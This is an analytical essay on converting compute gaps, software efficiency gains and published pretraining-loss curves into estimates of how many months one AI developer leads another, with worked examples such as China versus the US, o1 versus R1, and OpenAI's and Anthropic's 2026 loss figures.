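Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a limited time if developers take a larger share of the chips or train for longer. If the combined compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise from about 25% at the end of 2025 to 64% in two years and 100% in just under three years. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on chip production once the leading companies hold a much larger share of the total.

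Longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. There are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and on the trend Epoch AI measured, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up for it, growth in training compute would slow from 4 to 5 times a year to between 2.5 and 2.9 times a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

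The same compute ratio converts to more months when growth is slower. If an analyst lowers g from 4 to 2.5, the lead implied by a tenfold gap rises from 20 months to 30, even if the ratio between the two companies' compute hasn't changed.

The growth rate for the largest runs may also be wrong for a particular developer. Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Claude Opus 4.8, which came out in May 2026, was probably among the models that Kaplan placed below 10^26 FLOP. Even if it had used the full 10^26 FLOP, training compute would have grown only 1.6-fold a year from GPT-4 to that model. Converting a rival's compute gap with Opus at fourfold annual growth gives the time the industry's largest runs took to grow that much. Anthropic's own runs may have taken more or less time to do so.

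### Epoch AI's comparison of China and the rest of the world

In January 2025, Epoch AI published the main historical study of the gap between Chinese developers and others. Epoch counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in mainland China. From a database of 2,361 models, it took those that had been among the ten largest to date in their group. It then kept only language and multimodal models released since 2018, which left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere.

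Epoch AI fitted a trend to each group and allowed the growth rate to change once. It found no change outside China, where compute grew 4.8-fold a year. In China, the best fit had the rate changing in October 2021, after which compute grew 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level the non-Chinese trend had already reached.

The result depended on how Epoch AI chose between fits. It mainly scored them on how closely they matched the data, with a penalty for extra complexity. When two fits scored almost equally, it chose the one that better predicted data left out of the fitting, or the simpler one if their predictions were also about equally good. Without this tie-breaking rule, the Chinese trend would have had a sudden jump in April 2021 followed by 3.5-fold growth, and the non-Chinese growth rate would have been 4.3-fold. The two-year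 estimate would have become about 1.5 years. Using only the largest model to date instead of the top ten gave growth rates of 3.1-fold in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere.

Epoch AI's two-year figure is a forward-looking lead, meaning the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A backward-looking lead is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The two are equal when both sides grow at the same rate. When the rates differ, the formula should use the follower's future growth rate for the forward-looking lead and the leader's past growth rate for the backward-looking one.

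Both leads can be calculated from the study's figures. Chinese training compute growing 2.9-fold a year would increase about 8.4-fold in two years, so the gap in January 2025 must have been roughly 8.4-fold. The non-Chinese trend, growing 4.8-fold a year, had increased by the same factor in only 16 months.

| | Preferred fit | Alternative fit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year in China | 2.9 | 3.5 |
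| Growth per year elsewhere | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Implied compute gap | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Forward-looking lead | 24 months | 18 months |
| Backward-looking lead | 16 months | 15 months |

The choice of fit changes the forward-looking lead by six months but the backward-looking lead by only one. This is mostly because the forward-looking lead depends on the growth rate in China, which differs more between the two fits.

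Reaching the leader's old level is also different from catching up. If both trends in the preferred fit had continued, Chinese developers would have reached the non-Chinese level of January 2025 by January 2027. But the gap would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year, to about 23-fold. The backward-looking lead would then be 24 months, the same as the forward-looking lead in January 2025.

### What has happened since

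As far as outsiders can tell, Chinese training runs have kept growing at roughly the rate Epoch AI found. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024. If training compute grew 2.9-fold a year from there, it would reach 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2026. That month, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi-K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If Kimi-K3 uses one parameter in thirty for each token, like Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, and was trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its pretraining took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The share of parameters used and the number of tokens are both guesses, and V3 is a convenient starting point for the trend, so the close match is partly luck.

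If that guess is right, the largest known Chinese run of mid-2026 was slightly smaller than GPT-4's, which would make the backward-looking lead in training compute at least 40 months. This estimate compares the largest known runs rather than two groups of ten, so it isn't a direct update of Epoch AI's result. The lead would also be considerably shorter if a Chinese developer had secretly trained even one model with 10^26 FLOP on rented chips abroad.

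The gap in available compute is also wide. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest known data center.

An analyst can find the backward-looking lead over Horinger in two ways. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, and Horinger has about a fourteenth of that, or 105,000. The first Colossus site had roughly that many in September 2024, 26 months earlier. The formula gives almost the same answer, because a fourteenfold gap at 3.3-fold annual growth is 27 months. The two results aren't independent, since Epoch AI measured that growth rate from the opening of the first Colossus. But where the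 leader's history is known, an analyst can look up the date and doesn't need a growth rate.

### The same distinction in capability

Backward- and forward-looking leads can also differ when analysts measure capability directly. The blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both leads for Kimi-K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Looking backward is hard because companies release models only every few weeks or months, and two models rarely have the same score. Kimi-K3's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro. Counting from their release dates gave a lead of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while fitting smooth trends to American and Chinese models gave 6.1 months. Trends are less sensitive to the timing of individual releases, but they can hide a real break in the pace of progress. These results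 are near the low end of the historical range. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had an estimated score of 161. The Chinese trend reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Moonshot's steeper trend reaches it in December 2026, less than nine months after the announcement.

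The forward-looking lead is longer partly because Mythos Preview scored well above other American models of the time. A backward-looking comparison leaves out everything the leader has done since passing the follower's level, so a sudden jump by the leader does not affect it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and counting from that date would make the lead six weeks longer.

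### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

The lead implied by a compute gap can differ widely from the observed lead, as it does for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's model was the first of the new reasoning models, and R1 was the first well-known Chinese model to match it on many tests. Rough estimates based on Epoch AI's work put training compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1 and 4 × 10^24 for R1. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of Epoch AI's four-to-five range, this tenfold gap implies a lead of about 18 months.

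OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, just over four months later. The full version of o1 came out in December, less than seven weeks before R1.

The 18 months is the time the industry's largest runs took to grow tenfold. It doesn't mean that OpenAI had a model like R1 in the middle of 2023, when it had not yet released a reasoning model. To work out when OpenAI could first have built a model like R1, an analyst would also need to know when its researchers worked out the training method.

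Errors in the two compute estimates could explain part of the difference. The table converts several possible errors into months at 4.5-fold growth. The cases with independent errors treat each error factor as a 90% interval.

| Error in the estimates | Range of the gap | Range of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold in each, independent | 2.1 to 47 | 6 to 31 months |
| Threefold in each, in opposite directions | 1.1 to 90 | 1 to 36 months |
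| Thirtyfold for o1 and threefold for R1, independent | 0.3 to 360 | −10 to 47 months |

The last row may be the most realistic for o1. The estimate for o1 depends on the figure for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade allows for a thirtyfold error. A negative lead would mean that R1 took more compute than o1. The uncertainty is too large for the comparison to establish which model took more.

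Uncertainty about the growth rate affects the estimated lead less than uncertainty about the gap does. A tenfold gap converts to a lead of 25 months if compute grows threefold a year and 17 months if it grows fivefold, a much narrower range than even the one in the first row of the table.

At 4.5-fold growth a year, four months corresponds to a compute gap of about 1.7 times. Compute alone could explain the timing only if the estimated ratio were six times too high. R1's training is well documented, so nearly all of that error would probably have to be in the estimate for o1, whose true total would then be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of GPT-4's. That is possible, since OpenAI has never published a figure. But DeepSeek also had better algorithms and data, which let a later model reach the same performance with less compute.

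## Allowing for better algorithms and data

DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests with about a tenth of the training compute, if the rough estimates for both models are right. A lead calculated from compute alone ignores such differences in efficiency. To correct for them, an analyst needs to know how fast algorithms and data improve across the industry, and how much better one developer's are than the other's. Estimates of the industry's progress range from less than twofold to at least tenfold a year. The difference between two developers is usually secret, and it can change which of them appears to be ahead.

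### Effective compute

In a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Models of different sizes built with the same algorithms and data lie along a rising line. Better algorithms or data shift the line to the left, because each level of capability then takes less compute. If the shift is threefold, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces a model as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP before.

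That larger number is the run's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. Software progress is the yearly gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. If software progress is threefold a year, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train this year will take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after.

The old and new lines on the graph are parallel, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. This assumption matters a great deal when one developer has much more compute than another.

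### The extended formula

Suppose the leader trains with C_L FLOP, and its software makes each one worth s_L FLOP at the reference date. The follower's figures are C_F and s_F. The ratio of their effective compute is

(C_L × s_L) / (C_F × s_F) = R × A

where R is the ordinary compute gap and A is the leader's efficiency advantage, s_L / s_F. If training compute at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year and software progress is a, effective compute grows by g × a. The lead is the time that growth needs to cover the gap, so (g × a)^t = R × A, and

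t = ln(R × A) / ln(g × a)

If software isn't improving and both developers' software is equally good, a and A are both 1, and this formula reduces to the one for compute alone. The table applies this formula to a tenfold compute gap when compute grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Software progress per year | Equal software | Leader's software 3× better | Follower's software 3× better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4 months | 27.1 months | 9.6 months |
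| 3× | 10.6 months | 15.7 months | 5.6 months |
| 6× | 8.4 months | 12.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 10× | 7.3 months | 10.7 months | 3.8 months |

Faster software progress shortens the lead in time because the leader was at the follower's level more recently. It doesn't help the follower close the gap, since the leader's software improves just as fast and the follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute.

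Changing *a* can only make a lead larger or smaller, but changing *A* can reverse it. If the follower's software is ten times as efficient as the leader's, it cancels a tenfold compute gap, and any larger advantage puts the follower ahead.

### How fast software improves

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text, and fitted an equation of the form

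L = E + K/(q_N × N)^α + M/(q_D × D)^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in 6ND. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and K, M, α and β are constants. q_N and q_D measure how efficiently a model uses parameters and data, and the researchers assumed both grow exponentially with the calendar date. If both double, a developer needs half the parameters and half the tokens to reach the same loss, which takes a quarter of the compute.

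The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. That is 2.8-fold progress a year, which people usually round to three. A later recalculation with updated data gave a much wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The data end before reasoning models appeared, so threefold a year is a historical rate for pretraining and may be a poor guide to 2026.

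Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of loss. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b rises as software improves. To find k without mixing in software progress, they compared models within three of Meta's families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the models in each family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as many FLOP, or about six times.

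The estimate is very sensitive to k. When k is low, extra compute seems to add little, so the calculation credits more of the improvement to software. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives fourfold progress a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold a year. Following the most efficient models of each period, instead of the most capable, raises the central estimate to about ninefold a year.

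Both calculations largely leave out post-training, because developers publish so little about the compute they use for it. Ho's review tries to include it and arrives at a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, though Ho warns that the guess might change from one day to the next. If two developers have equal software and a tenfold compute gap, that range gives a lead of 5 to 13 months.

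One of the simpler pieces of evidence in the review is a comparison of two OpenAI models. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier but scores far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing this improvement with the effect of extra compute on other GPT models suggests that better algorithms and data had the same effect as multiplying training compute by two to five each year.

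Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that software progress is 4.5-fold a year but expects training compute to grow only 3.5-fold a year. Effective compute then grows about 16-fold a year, and a tenfold gap in training compute between developers with equal software is a lead of ten months. The lead is nearly the same if compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software improves threefold, because the formula depends only on the product of g and a.

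### Whether developers have equal software

The equation in Ho et al. (2024) has one value of q_N and one of q_D for each date, so it treats every developer as having the same software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would mean Anthropic could not have better algorithms than xAI, or xAI better ones than a university.

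The assumption can bias the result in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data, so it overestimates the value of data and underestimates software progress. If developers with better algorithms use less data because they need less, the fit overestimates software progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the original study. When true progress in data efficiency was 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% for a correlation of 0.5 and 93% for a correlation of −0.5.

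The direction of the bias is unclear, but some evidence suggests that the original estimate was too high. The exponent on data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, which keep algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 study's fit. A low exponent makes software progress look fast. Whitfill's first-pass correction divides the growth rate by nine. Applied to the whole estimate, it would cut progress from threefold a year to about 13% a year, and a tenfold compute gap would again be a lead of 17 months. Whitfill stresses that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the difference to the scale of the models in its data.

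Ho accepts that the assumption is false and that the objection could be devastating, but still thinks progress is severalfold per year, partly because different methods point to rapid progress. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use similar public data and pool developers. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues avoids part of the problem by estimating k within families of models, but it still measures the rise in b across models from different companies.

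Ho's review includes a case where assuming equal software gives an implausible result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If all developers had equal software, software would have improved fivefold in that month, a rate of 5^12, or about 240 million times, per year. It is far more likely that OpenAI already had better software than xAI when Grok 4 came out. In that case, the factor of five estimates A for these two companies and is not evidence about a.

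Developers also seem to make their large advances at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, tracks each company's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index over time. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025, which nostalgebraist suspects came from the same advance in reinforcement learning. If so, OpenAI's advantage in software probably widened for a year and then narrowed. The scores also reflect how much compute each company used, so they don't show how large that advantage was.

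### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. They trained small Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and small LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer saved a larger proportion of compute at larger scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute with either design.

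Most of the other changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each saved less than half the compute, and the saving hardly varied with scale. Extrapolating to the size of notable models in 2023, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from two innovations that help more in larger runs: the move to Transformers and the correction in 2022, with Chinchilla, to how developers split compute between parameters and data.

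This finding undermines the correction for software when the follower has less compute. In an extreme case, all of the measured threefold yearly progress comes from Transformers working better as training runs grow 4.5-fold a year. Both developers use Transformers, so an analyst would assume equal software and calculate a lead of 10.6 months for a tenfold compute gap. But the leader gets more from the same design because its run is larger. If efficiency rises threefold whenever compute rises 4.5-fold, it rises 5.4-fold when compute rises tenfold, so A is 5.4. The lead is then ln(54) / ln(13.5) years, or 18.4 months, the same as the estimate from compute alone.

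In that case, the apparent software progress was a benefit of growing compute, and a follower can't get that benefit without growing its own compute. The truth is probably somewhere between this extreme and the table's assumption of equal software.

The rate of progress also depends on the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold. An estimate of a that uses an old baseline may therefore be a poor guide to the advantage of this year's methods over last year's.

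These results are tentative. The largest models in the experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better than the experiments suggest if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers. The work doesn't cover post-training or innovations since 2023. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains don't explain well.

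Davidson (2026) offers a partial reply in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The paper is about whether AI systems could improve AI software ever faster without more chips, but its argument applies here too. In an invented example, mixture-of-experts saves only about 10% of training compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Someone measuring progress across those scales would mistake much of the effect of growing compute for the effect of new software. Davidson thinks AI companies measure progress every few months, when the scale has changed little, so their figures probably contain only a small error of this kind. Outsiders mostly have data covering long periods, and Davidson wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

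### Better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic" is misleading. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing the recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient.

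Changing both together produced a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined several improvements and measured a gain of 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. Analysts who multiply published gains together are therefore likely to overestimate a.

Patel and Han expect their low yearly rate to understate progress at the frontier, because many newer methods help only in large runs. But data quality might matter less there, since a large model can learn from mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity. They tested only public data, mostly different selections from the same web crawl, and left out synthetic data and any data that companies buy or commission.

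A better public dataset raises a but leaves A near 1, because a follower can download it as easily as the leader can. Private data can raise A for years. Redwood Research adds that paying people to write data or build environments for reinforcement learning doesn't multiply the value of compute the way a better algorithm does. A company can keep accumulating such data by spending money, as it does with chips, so including it in A is at best a convenience.

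*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) raises another problem, double-counting. It disputes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might call this a 1.5-fold efficiency gain. But an outsider who counts the FLOP actually performed has already included that gain in g, and would count it twice by adding it to a.

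The essay also considers nanochat, a model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for the original. The essay roughly attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6×), better learning algorithms (5×), code that runs faster on the hardware (2.5×) and better data (8×). Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of FLOP, together by 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

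The next table gives the lead that each estimate implies for a tenfold compute gap, with equal software and compute growing 4.5-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Software progress per year | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pretraining runs with public data, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 14.1 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 12.3 months |
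| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 10.6 months |
| Redwood Research | All training, guess for 2023–2025 | 4.5× | 9.2 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, from benchmark scores | about 6× | 8.4 months |
| Ho's review for Epoch AI | All training, best guess in 2026 | about 10× | 7.3 months |

The highest rate is more than six times the lowest, but the leads differ by only a factor of two because the formula uses logarithms.

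### Catching up and moving the frontier

All of these rates are lower than a recent estimate of how fast followers reduce the training compute needed to match existing models. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) identifies the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. Overall, the paper forecasts a reduction of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

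It can be much easier to reach a known capability level with little compute than to reach a new one. For example, a follower can distill a stronger model. Ho notes that distillation reduces the training compute needed to reach a capability level only if the teacher model has already reached it, so distillation doesn't advance the frontier.

A LessWrong commenter objected that the results of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. Without those models, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, so they account for only a small part of the result. But the commenter's broader suggestion of estimating separate rates, one for catching up with Llama and Grok and another for GPT, Claude and Gemini, seems right, because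 a follower can reduce compute faster when the model it is trying to match was inefficient.

The estimate may also be too high because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and because recent models think for longer when answering.

The frontier rate is better for measuring a backward-looking lead and the catch-up rate for a forward-looking one. For example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute and no growth in its own training compute would reach the leader's present level in about nine months at the catch-up rate of 20-fold a year. At the frontier rate of threefold a year, it would take 25 months. In either case, the leader would have advanced further in the meantime.

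### What outsiders can know about the leader's advantage

If outsiders know how much compute was used to train two equally capable models, they can use the ratio to calculate how much more efficiently one was trained. For R1 and o1, the estimated ratio is about ten. Ordinary progress in the four months between their releases, at sixfold a year, would account for a factor of nearly two. The remaining factor of about five could come from DeepSeek's own methods, from what it learned from other companies' models, or from an error in the estimate for o1. Outsiders can't tell how much comes from each because they don't know o1's training compute.

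Inferring A from capability also makes the compute estimate redundant. When Nesov cut the compute estimate for Anthropic's Opus models about fourfold, R fell by the same factor in any comparison with a rival, but the implied A rose to match, so R × A didn't change. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software progress is sixfold a year, an analyst who lowered R without raising A would shorten Anthropic's estimated lead by five months, even though neither company's models had changed.

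A company may not have a single value of A. In a reply on backslashN's page, Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 5.5 benefits from new methods that make pretraining about three times as efficient, while the larger Fable 5.2 was a further-trained version of a model that predates those methods. If so, a rival's A would differ by a factor of about three depending on which Claude model an analyst chose.

Outsiders know most about the software of open followers such as DeepSeek, which publish the design of their models and many of their training methods. A leader can copy whatever works, so a follower's advantage from published methods probably doesn't last. The leader's methods are mostly secret. McCandlish said Anthropic was more efficient but gave no number, which suggests the direction of A but not its size.

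The companies could narrow the uncertainty themselves, for instance by publishing pretraining loss, which reflects effective compute more directly than chip counts do. Kaplan writes that they rarely share such data. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged one reason when OpenAI released its own figures in November 2026, saying that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

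Without such figures, an analyst has to allow for a wide range of values. If A could be anywhere from one third to three, and software progress could be anywhere in Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold, a tenfold compute gap corresponds to a lead of 3 to 19 months. With a twofold gap, the same range for A means that either developer could be ahead.

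## Using pretraining loss to measure effective compute

A model's pretraining loss depends on the chips, algorithms and data used to pretrain it. If two developers tested their models on the same text, an analyst could compare their effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better software) without guessing the leader's efficiency advantage, A. According to 机器之心, Kaplan regards loss as a far better guide to a model's abilities than its total training FLOP. OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss curves in late 2026, during a debate about whether developers should agree to limit loss. But each company used its own test, so the curves do not yet show which company is ahead.

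### Reading loss back as compute

To measure loss, a developer runs a base model (one without post-training) on text the model has not seen. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the whole text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Researchers also call this average log-perplexity. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's test is about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%.

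A scaling law relates loss to compute:

L = E + kC^(−γ)

L is the loss, C is the effective compute of pretraining, and k and γ are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can always predict, for instance, which name a programmer will choose for a variable. For two models on the same curve, k cancels:

C_2 / C_1 = ((L_1 − E) / (L_2 − E))^(1/γ)

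Suppose γ is 0.15 and the floor, E, is 0.6. GPT-4's loss is then 0.31 above the floor and Astra's is 0.161 above it, a ratio of 1.93. Raising this ratio to the power of 1/0.15 gives 79, so Astra had 79 times as much effective compute as GPT-4. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13.5-fold a year (4.5-fold from training compute and threefold from software), this gap is about 20 months of progress.

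A γ of 0.15 is close to what the Chinchilla experiments imply. E is harder to choose because it depends on the test text. The Chinchilla study estimated E at 1.69 for its own text, but that value can't be used here because it is higher than every loss OpenAI has published. The table keeps γ at 0.15 and varies only E.

| Assumed E | Effective compute, Astra relative to GPT-4 | Equivalent progress at 13.5× a year |
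|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3× | 5.5 months |
| 0.3 | 6.5× | 9 months |
| 0.5 | 20× | 14 months |
| 0.6 | 79× | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 3,800× | 38 months |

The low values of E are hard to believe. On rough estimates, training compute alone grew about fiftyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, and software improved too. If GPT-6.2 Astra used at least as much compute as GPT-6 Astra, effective compute must have grown more than fiftyfold, which requires an E above about 0.57. E must also be below 0.732, the lowest loss OpenAI has reported. Even within this narrow range, the growth in effective compute is very uncertain, because the estimate rises without limit as E approaches Astra's loss.

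A developer could narrow the range with its own experiments. Suppose OpenAI trained two models with the same software and found that ten times the compute lowered the loss from 0.91 to 0.86. The curve would have to pass through both points, so each value of E would determine γ. Astra would then have about 1,500 times GPT-4's effective compute if E were 0 and 5,300 times if E were 0.6. That is less than a fourfold difference, compared with 24-fold in the table. OpenAI's chart plots loss only against date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP, which would help outsiders calibrate the formula, at least for models that use the same software.

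### OpenAI's curve and its bend

Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a very good predictor of text, and that developers should therefore compare their progress by perplexity. The chart covers 13 models, tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company held out of training.

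GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91. The loss then barely changed for almost three years. It was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3, and GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception at 0.876. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 it was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, analyzed the curve two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. METR gives a range of four to ten for this factor, depending on the fitting method.

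The change looks even larger when the formula converts it to effective compute. With γ at 0.15 and E at 0.6, a fall of 0.022 from a loss of 0.90 means effective compute grew only 1.7-fold in a year, well below the growth in the industry's largest training runs. A fall of 0.156 means it grew about 130-fold. OpenAI can't have bought 130 times as much training compute in a year, so most of the change must come from better software, gains built up earlier, or the way OpenAI measured loss.

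gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for built-up gains and criticizes METR for leaving this explanation out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished the model code-named Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its stored-up research and scaled up several times in quick succession, using chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the timing well, and it would make the steep part of the curve a poor basis for a forecast, because OpenAI can only use up a two-year backlog once.

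The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. The test consists of code, and developers have focused more on code when training recent models. Loss on code could therefore fall quickly even if a model's predictions of other text improved much less. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Across 19 open models, losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material were strongly correlated, and the choice among them hardly affected the results. But OpenAI may have changed its training data more sharply than the developers of those models. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

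A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for this. If the new tokens were 10% longer on average, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a 10% higher loss per token, because the same total loss would be divided among fewer tokens. That could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain a bend in February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

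### Anthropic's curve and why the values don't compare

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses, going back to Claude 1. The losses and dates below come from 机器之心, except for the release date of Fable 5.2. 机器之心 gives it as September, but Anthropic released the model on 9 November.

| Model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
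| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Strongest internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses directly would give absurd results. Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, which would give Anthropic about 2,400 times as much effective compute if E is 0 and γ is 0.15. If E is 0.6, the formula gives no result because Fable's loss is below that floor. Yet on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Fable scores 179.4 and Astra 176.4, and even that small gap may be inflated because Anthropic tested Fable in its best internal configuration.

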